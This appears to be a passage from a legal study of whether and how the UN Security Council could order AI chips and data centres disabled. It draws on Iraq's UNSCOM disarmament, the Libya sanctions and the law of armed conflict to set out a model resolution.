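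On balance, it seems better to treat any command that nobody can undo as force. The textual argument against this is reasonable, but by the same logic a cyber operation that blew up a power station would also be a measure short of force if civilians sent the command. A lock that the vendor can lift is much closer to an embargo, because the owner keeps the hardware and can use it again by complying.

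The Council could avoid much of this argument by stating the order in a resolution under Chapter VII without specifying an article. The order would then be lawful whichever article covered it. But if the Council expressly acted under Article 41, as it did when it sanctioned Iran in December 2006, a state could not safely rely on the resolution to ruin chips.

Whether anyone has to obey the Council may also depend on whether disabling the chips counts as force. The Council can order every state to carry out measures short of force under Article 41, but without the special agreements on troops it can only authorize willing states to use force. If permanently ruining chips is force, the Council could permit the United States to have an American vendor send the command, but it probably could not require the United States to do so.

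### How an order reaches a company

A Council decision binds states rather than companies, so a chip vendor's home government has to turn it into an order under its own law, with penalties for companies that disobey. The *Tallinn Manual* describes the same route for internet service providers, noting that governments might have to pass legislation to compel them.

Some countries have had such laws for decades. The US United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with a foreign country when the Council has called for this under Article 41. Britain's United Nations Act of 1946 lets the government make whatever orders it needs to apply Article 41 measures. Both powers are tied to Article 41, so a government that classified a permanent shutdown as force would have to find its authority elsewhere. The American wording is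 well suited to forbidding a company to do business with a data centre, but it less obviously allows the president to make a company send a command that destroys a customer's property.

The Council might also address companies directly. De Souza Dias notes that some Council resolutions already make demands of armed groups and individuals, and that on one view these demands are legally binding. She suggests that the Council could likewise require cryptocurrency exchanges to check their transactions against sanctions lists. A vendor named in a resolution would find it hard to claim ignorance of it. But only a national government could fine the company or prosecute its managers, so addressing companies directly would add pressure more than enforcement power. De Souza Dias also expects that states using digital technology to carry out military measures would need to partner with the companies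 that control it, and she wants safeguards to hold those companies accountable.

The best precedent for cutting off technical support is the embargo on Libya in March 1992. Resolution 748 required all states to prohibit the supply of aircraft and aircraft components to Libya, and the servicing of Libyan aircraft, "by their nationals or from their territory". The ban also covered airworthiness certificates and insurance, according to the UN's summary and the European regulation that implemented the resolution. The Council was exploiting an aircraft's dependence on its manufacturer long after the sale. A data centre depends on its chip vendor in a similar way, though for software as well as parts.

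The orders reached private companies quickly. The Council adopted the resolution on 31 March, to take effect on 15 April. On 14 April the European Economic Community adopted EEC Regulation 945/92 (1992), which prohibited anyone from supplying the parts or services, directly or indirectly. Under a similar British ban that year, *The Serbia and Montenegro (United Nations Sanctions) Order 1992*, "no person" could service an aircraft of Serbia or Montenegro without a government licence. An order about AI chips could take the same form, with "update" or "repair" in place of "service".

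The Libyan ban required other states to turn away flights to and from Libya, but Libya remained free to fly its aircraft at home for as long as it could maintain them. A ban on updates would similarly leave a state free to run a data centre for as long as it could maintain it.

The Council has already banned exports of AI hardware to one country, although AI was not the reason. Paragraph 7 of Resolution 2397 (2017) prohibits all states from supplying North Korea with industrial machinery, defined by chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code. Chapter 84 includes computers and chapter 85 includes integrated circuits. An exporter might argue that a server is not "industrial", but the customs codes are more precise than that word. The paragraph covers only goods, so the Libyan resolution is the better model for services. A drafter would need to combine the two and add software, which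 neither text mentions.

The Council set a milder precedent with Iraq in May 2002, when Resolution 1409 approved a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses, including certain computers. UN weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency screened export contracts, and the Council's sanctions committee decided whether to allow any listed items. That approach would suit chips that a country might need for hospitals or universities, but it would control only new imports, not chips already installed.

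A data centre's operator, which may be foreign, can also turn the chips off, and can do so today without special hardware. If an American cloud company ran the site, the "by their nationals" wording would let the Council require the United States to order the company to shut it down, although the target state could send police to keep the machines running. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips, is not a UN member, so Article 25 does not bind it in its own right. But the Council usually addresses such orders to "all States", and Taiwan has voluntarily applied UN sanctions on North Korea.

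Companies and owners could also go to court, and would have a strong reason to if their chips stopped working. In the *Kadi* case in 2008, the EU's highest court struck down an EU measure that froze a man's assets on the Council's instructions, because it violated his rights under EU law. The judges did not question that the resolution prevailed in international law. A government could therefore lose in its own courts and still be obliged to comply with a Council resolution.

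Governments sometimes refuse outright to apply sanctions. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. The two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* treats this dependence on member states as the most important limit on the Council's power. The limit could be more serious for AI chips, because one uncooperative country with spare data centres could rent the target the computing power that everyone else had cut off.

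### A model resolution

Suppose a state that is not a permanent member of the Council has joined a treaty that caps any single cluster at 20,000 advanced AI chips, but is running 100,000 at one site. The treaty's inspectorate has reported the breach, and the state has ignored the Council's demand to pause. An earlier model from the same site showed dangerous abilities in tests. A local company operates the site, using chips from an American vendor. A resolution could, in summary, read as follows:

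1. The Council determines that the operation of the cluster, the dangerous abilities of a model trained there and the state's refusal to pause together constitute a threat to international peace and security.
2. Acting under Chapter VII, it decides that the state shall make the operator stop all work on the AI chips within 72 hours, leave them in place and preserve the records of what they ran.
3. It decides that all states shall prohibit the supply of chips, parts, software updates, licences and engineering support to the site, by their nationals or from their territory. They shall also stop anyone from renting the operator computing power elsewhere. A state whose companies can suspend the chips reversibly shall require them to do so.
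4. It creates an inspection commission, with UNSCOM as a model, to count and seal the chips and to remove the 80,000 above the limit.
5. If the commission reports after 30 days that the chips are still running, the Council authorizes states that have notified the Secretary-General to use all necessary measures to disable the AI chips at that site, including a permanent remote command, and for no other purpose.
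6. It exempts storage systems and ordinary servers. A committee may release a fixed number of sealed chips for hospitals, emergency services and other essential civilian uses.
7. The supply ban and the authorization expire after twelve months unless the Council renews them.

The finding rests on more than the breach, because the breach alone would be a weak basis. The shutdown order comes before any removal because the state can comply in an afternoon and the Council could reverse the order if the inspectors found the danger was smaller than it had thought. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, with its cooling, draws something like 150 megawatts, and a sudden fall in that demand is hard to fake.

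The deadline has a precedent in Resolution 678, which in November 1990 gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait and authorized force if it did not. With such a clause, governments do not need a second vote after the deadline, but some would refuse to support the resolution for that reason. They could ask for the authorization to go into a separate resolution, which would make the threat less credible. Naming the permanent command settles in advance whether the authorization covers it. The requirement to notify the Secretary-General comes from the 2011 resolution on Libya's airspace, and through it the Council would at least know who was acting in its name.

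Such orders normally include exemptions. The Council allowed humanitarian flights into Libya case by case in 1992, and when it banned machinery for North Korea it exempted spare parts for civilian passenger aircraft. An exemption based on what AI chips are used for would be easy to abuse, because an operator can switch a chip within minutes from analyzing medical scans to training a model. Exempting a fixed number of chips is safer, because a few thousand cannot do the work of 100,000 even if the operator lies to inspectors about their use. Leaving storage running would let customers retrieve their data, which some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf could not do after the Iranian strikes.

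The Libyan sanctions had no end date and applied until the Council decided that Libya had complied. The model resolution has an end date so that no state can claim years later that the authorization is still in force. Expiry would not restore chips that inspectors had removed or a remote command had ruined, so inspectors should store removed chips under seal before anyone destroys them.

If the state refused, the American vendor could end its support within days, but with today's hardware the cluster would probably keep training for months. The inspectors could not get in, and after 30 days the only remaining tool would be force, possibly an air strike.

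With the offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, the vendor's home state could disable chips by blocking licence renewals, without anyone entering the country. If each chip needed a new licence every 30 days and the renewal dates were spread evenly, about 3,300 chips would stop working each day, and the training run would probably fail well before the last chip stopped. This would work only if the vendor had built the licensing into the chips before selling them and the operator did not manage to break it. It would not affect a state that made its own chips.

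## What did the Council order in Iraq, and how was it carried out?

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms for a permanent ceasefire with Iraq. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the previous August, and a coalition led by the United States had driven it out in a six-week war that ended on 28 February. Coalition troops were still on Iraqi soil, and sanctions still stopped Iraq from exporting oil. Twelve members voted for the resolution, including all five permanent members. Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2016). Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April.

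### What Iraq had to give up

Section C of UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to "unconditionally accept the destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The requirement also covered stocks of chemical and biological agents, components, and all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities for chemical and biological weapons. Iraq could keep its conventional arms and shorter-range missiles.

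The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and gave the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had inspectors. UNSCOM was to assist the IAEA and could choose undeclared sites for it to search. The German lawyer Marauhn explains that the procedure also depended on the type of weapon. Iraq had to surrender chemical and biological items to UNSCOM, destroy its own missiles while inspectors watched, and place any nuclear material usable in weapons in the IAEA's exclusive custody.

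Iraq also had to promise never to rebuild any of this. All other states had to stop supplying Iraq with the banned items, including licensed technology and technical support, even if their companies had already signed contracts. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

The timetable was very optimistic. Iraq had fifteen days to declare all the prohibited items it owned. The UN and the IAEA would then draw up plans to destroy them within 45 days of the Council approving the plans. The Council did so on 17 June 1991, so the destruction was due to finish by about the beginning of August, but inspectors were still working in Iraq seven years later.

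### Which power was the Council using?

The Council said that it was acting under Chapter VII but did not name an article. The legal basis mattered because, as Marauhn points out, Iraq had no earlier legal duty to destroy some of the arsenals covered by the order. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and the International Court of Justice had held in 1986 that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself. Iraq had therefore been entitled to own the chemical weapons and missiles that the Council ordered it to give up.

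Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, is the most natural basis for the disarmament order, because the Council can tell a government to dismantle its own missiles without using force. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* places two other parts of the same resolution, both unusual, under Article 41. The Council had a commission mark out the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and it made Iraq pay compensation for the invasion, which eventually came to about $52.4 billion. Article 41 can presumably cover the destruction of missiles if it is broad enough to cover fixing a border.

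The argument for Article 42 is that the Council had authorized force in November 1990, and disarming Iraq can be seen as the last stage of the same enforcement action. But UNSCOM had no troops, and its inspectors could enter a building only if Iraqi guards let them in, which makes it hard to call their work military action.

Marauhn argued that the Council did not need to fit its order under Article 41 or Article 42. He found no evidence that the Charter's drafters meant to limit the Council to the measures those articles describe. He relied on a 1962 opinion in which the International Court of Justice presumed that UN action is lawful if it is appropriate for one of the organisation's stated purposes. He also quoted the American lawyer Oscar Schachter, who thought Chapter VII left room for "almost any action" reasonably related to continued peace in the Gulf.

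Marauhn thought this power had limits and that the measures had to be proportionate. The Council would have gone too far, in his view, if it had disarmed Iraq completely without regard to Iraq's legitimate security. He found the permanent ban and its monitoring harder to justify under Article 39 than the destruction, because they reached far beyond the immediate crisis. He also repeated another scholar's suggestion that Iraq's duties might eventually lapse if the Middle East never became a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which the Council had named as a goal.

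Another view is that Iraq was bound because it agreed to the terms. The ceasefire took effect only when Iraq formally notified the UN of its acceptance, and the Council used the words "accept", "undertake" and "agree" to set out what Iraq had to do. In August 1991 the Council condemned Iraq's conduct as a "material breach", a term from the law of treaties. Iraq had little choice after losing the war, but coercion voids a treaty only if the force behind it was unlawful, and the Council had authorized this war.

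Later in 1991, the Council extended Iraq's duties in Resolutions 707 and 715. Iraq refused to accept them, but the Council treated them as binding, which suggests that Iraq's duties did not rest on consent alone.

The source of Iraq's duties affects how useful the precedent is. If they came from Iraq's consent, the case is a poor guide to what the Council could order a state that has not just lost a war. If they came from Article 41, the Council could give a similar order to any state after a finding under Article 39, and could require every other state to help. To act under Article 42, it would first have to consider milder measures inadequate. The source also affects what happens after a breach. If the ceasefire was a bargain, breaking it might revive the coalition's permission to use force. The UN secretary-general suggested this after an air raid in January 1993, in remarks quoted by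 Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Zedalis (1999) doubted that Resolution 687 clearly permitted force over inspections.

Article 41 seems the best legal basis for the disarmament duties, with Iraq's acceptance explaining only the timing of the ceasefire. But Iraq's consent mattered a great deal in practice. The Council approved long-term monitoring in October 1991, but the monitoring could not begin properly until Iraq gave in and accepted the plan in late 1993.

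### How the inspections worked

UNSCOM had few precedents to follow. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the body that later replaced UNSCOM, the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, governments were still negotiating the one on chemical weapons, and no international system existed for verifying missiles. UNSCOM could draw on the IAEA's nuclear inspections and on some arms agreements, including ones on missiles, that provided for on-site inspection. The secretary-general appointed a Swedish diplomat, Rolf Ekéus, to run UNSCOM, with an American deputy, Robert Gallucci, and nineteen other members. In the first months its headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts.

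An exchange of letters with Iraq in May 1991 gave the inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice, interview people, copy records, take photographs from the air and the ground, and send samples abroad for analysis. The IAEA's first team arrived that month, and UNSCOM's first team followed in June.

Iraq declared what it had, the inspectors checked the declaration, and the weapons were then destroyed, removed or disabled under supervision. To check a declaration, UNSCOM drew up a "material balance": it added up everything Iraq had imported or made, subtracted what Iraq had fired, lost or destroyed, and asked Iraq about the remainder. Foreign suppliers' records were valuable because Iraq could not alter them. Inspectors usually did not tell their Iraqi escorts where they were going until they arrived.

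In Resolution 699, the Council approved the destruction plans and made Iraq liable for the full cost. But Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms until 1996, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments. By October 1996 it had spent close to $120 million, and Ekéus warned that it would have to start shutting down its work in Iraq in January unless oil money arrived. An oil-for-food programme began just in time, and 0.8% of the proceeds went to the inspections.

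In August 1991, the Council responded to Iraq's first false declarations with Resolution 707. It demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure", access to records, and permission for inspection flights. It also decided that Iraq no longer had any ownership interest in the nuclear items awaiting destruction or removal, and Marauhn notes a similar provision for the other weapons. Iraq could therefore no longer argue that inspectors were seizing its property.

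With Resolution 715 in October, the Council moved from destroying old weapons to preventing new ones. This was more intrusive in some ways, because inspectors would now monitor lawful factories indefinitely. Many chemicals have both military and civilian uses, so the monitoring plan sorted them into two lists. Iraq could use chemicals on one list if it reported them regularly, but it needed UNSCOM's prior agreement to use those on the other.

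Once Iraq accepted monitoring, UNSCOM set up a permanent centre in Baghdad, which had up to 100 staff by 1998. It put cameras and sensors in factories, tagged equipment, sampled air and soil, and flew over sites by helicopter. In March 1996 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1051, which also required Iraq and its suppliers to report shipments of listed dual-use goods. Inspectors could then follow an item from the border to the factory that had ordered it.

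### What the inspectors destroyed

By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it, according to UNSCOM (1998). It had also supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, six mobile launchers, 60 fixed launch pads (some unfinished) and 30 chemical warheads.

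The chemical weapons took longest to destroy. Moving them was dangerous, so inspectors brought the destruction equipment to Iraq. At Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, they used an incinerator for mustard agent and a plant that broke down nerve agents with water and other chemicals. One team found 463 rockets too unstable to move and destroyed them where they were stored. *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed* reports that the destruction operation lasted two years, ended in June 1994 and involved about 100 experts from 23 countries. The IAEA removed weapons-usable uranium from Iraq and sent some of it, originally Soviet, to Moscow for dilution.

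The IAEA also found conclusive evidence that Iraq had been trying to build an implosion bomb. When the Council condemned the raid on Osirak ten years earlier, it had noted that the agency's safeguards in Iraq were working satisfactorily. Those safeguards did not cover the bomb programme because Iraq had not declared it.

The accounting was best for missiles, because a single foreign supplier had provided serial numbers. UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999) gives the following account of what happened to the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq said it had imported.

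| What happened to them | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 |

UNSCOM considered that it had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 imported missiles. That is an impressive result, but the last two rows make it harder to credit the inspectors with the missiles' destruction. Iraq still had 133 imported missiles after the war, and UNSCOM watched it destroy only about a third of them. Years later, inspectors dug up the wreckage of the other 85 and matched engine parts from 83. They never verified what had become of seven missiles that Iraq had built itself.

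### The animal-feed plant at Al Hakam

Al Hakam was in the desert about 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad and had some twenty large buildings on a site of roughly three kilometres by six. Iraq built it in 1988 to make biological weapons and converted it to civilian use before UNSCOM first visited in 1991. Inspectors found it producing a bacterial insecticide and making, or trying to make, yeast for animal feed. The same fermenters had made agents for weapons. The plant stayed open and expanded between 1991 and 1995, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003).

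Inspectors disagreed about whether Al Hakam could make biological weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* describes tanks that Iraqi engineers had taken from different plants and welded together with mismatched pipes. They were crude, but one inspector thought them good enough to grow anthrax. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, found them suspiciously small for making animal feed. Some of the site's design features also had no obvious purpose in a feed plant, according to UN reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). But in 1994 an internal UNSCOM report concluded that the site could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated some inspectors, according to the chronology CBW Events.

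Iraq's purchases helped settle the argument over its biological programme, which the equipment alone had not done. By 1995 former suppliers had told UNSCOM about selling Iraq specialised equipment and large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq could not give a legitimate use for all of it. On 1 July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological programme but still denied putting the agents into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons industries and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and had deployed them.

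UNSCOM decided to destroy the whole plant. Iraqi workers did the demolition over more than a month in 1996, supervised by twenty people from seven countries, according to a United Nations press release (1996). The workers blew up every building, wrecked several hundred pieces of equipment and set the remains in concrete so that nobody could repair them. The inspectors gave some furniture and air conditioners back to the Iraqi authorities and tagged key dual-use items for monitoring. They left the roads intact so that they could drive back to check for rebuilding.

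The inspectors treated other sites more leniently. A plant at Al Dora had made botulinum toxin for the weapons programme, but it had been built to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccines. UNSCOM destroyed about 40 pieces of equipment used for the toxin, disabled the air-handling system, and tagged the remaining fermenters and centrifuges. It placed facilities that had only stored bacteria or supplied parts under monitoring rather than ordering their destruction.

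So the inspectors sorted dual-use equipment mainly by what Iraq had done with it. A test based on capability would have required closing every vaccine plant and possibly some breweries. But relying on past use requires knowing the history, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that much of the evidence about the vaccine plant came from Iraq's own declarations and the memories of the plant's staff. Sorting equipment this way also left Iraq's expertise untouched. In 1999 UNSCOM warned that Iraq still had the industry and knowledge to produce biological agents quickly and in volume.

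### Concealment and standoffs

Almost immediately, in April 1991, Iraq decided to cheat by keeping two-thirds of its working long-range missiles and hiding its entire biological weapons programme. That summer, apparently worried about what inspectors would find, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. In March 1992 it admitted destroying 92 undeclared missiles and more than 24,000 undeclared chemical munitions.

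The Council wanted the weapons destroyed, but Iraq broke Resolution 687 by destroying them without witnesses. Iraq then had to prove that it no longer owned items it had denied owning, a problem that was never fully solved. It said that the records were missing, and its credibility was already poor. After Hussein Kamel defected, Iraqi officials led Ekéus to a large store of weapons documents at a chicken farm. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years and revised some of its earlier favourable findings.

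Iraq physically obstructed inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired shots to stop them from photographing trucks carrying away nuclear equipment. In September Iraq held an IAEA team in a car park for four days, and the following year it kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture. UNSCOM responded by investigating Iraq's concealment efforts. In March 1997 a special team inspected seventeen sites connected with those efforts, most of them belonging to the intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam Hussein.

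By then the permanent members were becoming divided. In June 1997 the Council unanimously condemned Iraq for blocking access. When the Council threatened in October to restrict Iraqi officials' travel, China, France and Russia abstained, along with Egypt and Kenya, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). Within weeks Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. The Council then imposed the restrictions unanimously, but Iraq had learned that the members disagreed about how hard to press it. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* lists unity among the permanent members as a prerequisite for effective inspection.

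In February 1998 the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated special rules for inspecting eight presidential sites, and the Council warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq violated the agreement. Tensions eased until August, when Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, pointing out that the Council had made Iraq, which controlled the evidence, responsible for disclosure.

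Both positions were reasonable in a way. Some of the gaps in Iraq's accounting were serious. For instance, Iraq could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and said their contents would have decayed long ago, but when inspectors tested similar shells in 1998, the mustard was still 94 to 97% pure. However, UNMOVIC's inspectors later admitted that proving a negative is in many cases a "mission impossible", and Iraq saw little reward for trying because it had concluded that the oil embargo would stay however much it cooperated. Iraq suspended cooperation with the disarmament inspections on 5 August 1998 and ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October.

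### Spying and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was a cover for Western intelligence, and the complaint was partly right. UNSCOM depended on governments for nearly everything. In 1998 its New York office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them experts lent by member states. Governments provided its surveillance aircraft and analysed its samples, sometimes in a single national laboratory and without giving Iraq a portion to test. A few governments also supplied intelligence about where to look.

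This help was hard to refuse, because a commission needs good intelligence to find weapons that a state is hiding. But a team searching a Republican Guard barracks for hidden documents also learns things that would help someone plan to bomb the barracks. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM's operations for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNMOVIC later acknowledged a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under the influence of the United States and, to a lesser degree, the United Kingdom.

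The inspections had ended by the time that report appeared. Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, withdrew the inspectors on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

### UNMOVIC

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. On 17 December 1999 it created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC, by Resolution 1284. Eleven members voted in favour, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, headed UNMOVIC.

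Many of UNMOVIC's rules were a direct response to the spying affair. Nearly all its staff were UN employees, so they answered to the UN and not to a government that paid their salaries. It bought most of its own equipment and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 states. Governments could give it intelligence, but it would give none back. It had each sample tested by at least two laboratories and gave Iraq a portion of the sample.

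Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and admitted it only in November 2002, under threat of war. By the end of February 2003 it had more than 200 staff in the country. They supervised the destruction of about 70 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which had exceeded the permitted range in tests, but found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The UN withdrew them in March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

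UNMOVIC judged the whole effort fairly positively. It concluded that monitoring had stopped the banned missile projects that Iraq tried to continue in 1992 and 1993, and that Iraq resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were away. Inspectors have an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but they also cite Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis, who said that the inspections had deterred them.

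### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the missing weapons. It could go anywhere and question captured officials, which no UN inspector had been able to do freely. Its final head, Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, published its main report in the autumn of 2004.

The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in the same year, and the group found no credible signs that it had resumed production. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though the group could not fully document this. The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991.

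By the end of 1992, Iraq had secretly destroyed most of what UNSCOM would spend its later years looking for, probably because it feared that inspectors would find it. The inspectors' largest contribution was destroying Iraq's declared chemical stockpile, which they finished in 1994. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq gave up hope of obtaining advanced biological weapons quickly only when UNSCOM demolished the Al Hakam plant in 1996.

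The elimination was incomplete. The group found a small number of old chemical munitions, and in 2014 The New York Times reported that American troops had found about 5,000 over the years, many of them corroded and all made before 1991. The group also believed that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

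## What would an authorization make lawful, and could states stretch it later?

A Council authorization lifts the bans on force and coercive intervention, but only for the states and acts the resolution covers. If the Council permits a coalition to seize the chips at one data centre, its soldiers may enter the country to do so, and the target state cannot lawfully claim self-defence against them. The same soldiers would break the law if they then destroyed a data centre the resolution did not cover. The Council can also act earlier than a state acting alone. Self-defence requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, whereas the Council, as Graham notes, may authorize force against a threat that is not yet imminent. A dangerous model still in training could be such a threat.

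### Treaties, trade rules and contracts

Disabling compute could breach a state's treaties on trade or investment as well as the Charter. Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over those treaties. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to the Council's decisions in 1992, in two cases that Libya brought over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie. Libya said the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, let it try the two suspects itself, and it asked the Court to stop Britain and the United States from coercing it into handing them over. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which required Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request, because the duty to carry out the Council's decision prevailed over the Montreal Convention. The judges reached this view only "prima facie", on an urgent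 application, but according to *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* it follows from the Charter's wording and from the constant practice of states.

A treaty that conflicts with a Council decision stays in force. Article 103 sets it aside only to the extent of the conflict, and only while the conflict lasts. If sanctions restrict shipping on the Danube, the treaty that guarantees navigation there survives, and the navigation rights return when the sanctions end. This could matter to a foreign company whose data centre is covered by an investment treaty promising compensation for seized property. The host state could obey an order to shut the site down and still pay the owner, so Article 103 arguably would not release it from paying.

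Article 103 refers to "obligations", and a state with permission to act has no obligation to do so. This problem arose in the British case of Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British troops detained in Iraq in 2004 under a Council authorization. He argued that Article 103 could not override his human rights, because the Council had permitted Britain to detain people but had not required it to. The House of Lords rejected this argument in 2007. Lord Bingham accepted the academic view that Article 103 covers what the Council authorizes as well as what it requires, because the Council uses authorizations as a substitute for acting directly. That seems right, but other courts may disagree, so it is safer, where possible, to draft a resolution that requires states to act ("shall") than one that only permits them to ("may").

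The difference between a Council order and Council permission matters in trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a member to ban exports to another member or to treat it worse than others, and an order to cut off a data centre could require both. The main WTO treaty on goods has an exception for action a state takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security. The treaty on services, which would cover software support and rented computing power, has the same exception. A state that the Council orders to stop supplying chips therefore has a good defence. A state that only has permission to stop would probably have to rely on the exception for essential security interests, and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review how states use that exception.

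A vendor's contract with a data centre is not an international agreement, so Article 103 does not affect it directly. The vendor's protection comes from national law. If its government forbids it to send updates, its home courts will normally excuse it for not sending them. Its excuse would be weaker if it sent a shutdown command that its government had permitted but not ordered. Courts in the target state might not excuse the vendor at all, and could award damages against its local assets. The Council dealt with a similar problem in 1991, when Resolution 687 required all states, including Iraq, to ensure that no Iraqi claimant could sue over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. An order against AI compute would need a similar clause, which should probably also cover claims by foreign customers, since some will have paid for computing time in advance.

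### What an authorization does not excuse

Peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, are rules so fundamental that states cannot agree to set them aside. Graham thinks the Council probably cannot authorize a breach of one. *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* describes this as a widely held view that some lawyers reject, and calls this limit on the Council more theoretical than real. An order to ruin computer chips would not by itself breach a peremptory norm, but the way states carried it out might.

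The Council must also keep within the Charter's purposes and principles, but this limit is loose. Graham finds no sign in the Council's practice that the necessity and proportionality tests for self-defence also restrict the Council. But states that carry out an authorization may still have their own treaties and laws limiting the force they can use.

The most important limit is the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight and applies equally to an aggressor, a victim and a coalition with the Council's permission. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this law to the drone strikes of March 2026, and much of its reasoning would also apply to an authorized strike.

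Suppose a coalition with an authorization plans to bomb a building that houses a large AI cluster in one hall and servers for hospital records and bank payments in another. The coalition must first establish that the building is a military objective. The building must make an effective contribution to military action through its current or intended use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A cluster that runs the army's targeting software would qualify, but one on which a private company is training a civilian model probably would not, however dangerous the model might be. The prevailing view is that attackers must treat the building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's sites "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy's military, but an attacker must establish that role before striking.

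The rule against attacking civilian objects could make air strikes on the most worrying AI cluster unlawful even if the Council authorized them, because that cluster might have no military use. The Council might not be able to override the rule through Article 103, because the rule is also part of customary law, and in 2022 the UN's International Law Commission included the basic rules of the law of armed conflict in a list of peremptory norms. The coalition could argue that it was fighting to stop the training run, so destroying the cluster was a military advantage by definition. That argument is circular, and it would make anything the Council named a lawful target. Seizing the chips or locking them remotely without damage would be safer, because the strictest targeting rules apply to attacks.

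If the army does use the cluster, the coalition must ask whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Just Security, lawyers disagree about how to count the hospital and bank servers:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside it does not count.
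- The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks attackers must count those servers, and must take feasible steps to spare them.

On both views, attackers must count the deaths and injuries they can foresee outside the building. If patients would die because doctors could not open their records, those deaths weigh against the strike. Trouble with bank accounts does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Attackers may struggle to foresee these harms, because outsiders seldom know which services a particular data centre supports.

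Attackers must also take feasible precautions. In the Red Cross's view, if a cyber operation against the cluster would achieve the same result as a bomb with less harm to civilians, they would have to choose the cyber operation. The 30-day deadline in the model resolution could help by giving hospitals and banks time to move their data. The target state must take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military targets, so it should not put hospital servers beside a military cluster to protect the cluster.

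### Courts that reviewed how governments carried out Council measures

No court has a clear power to annul a Council resolution, but several have ruled against governments for the way they carried one out. In *Kadi*, a lower EU court thought it could check a resolution only against peremptory norms. The EU's highest court was much less deferential and struck down the asset freeze.

The European Court of Human Rights heard Al-Jedda's case and ruled in 2011 that judges should presume the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless the Council says so in clear and explicit language. The court found nothing in the resolution that required Britain to detain him indefinitely without charge, and held that Britain had violated his rights.

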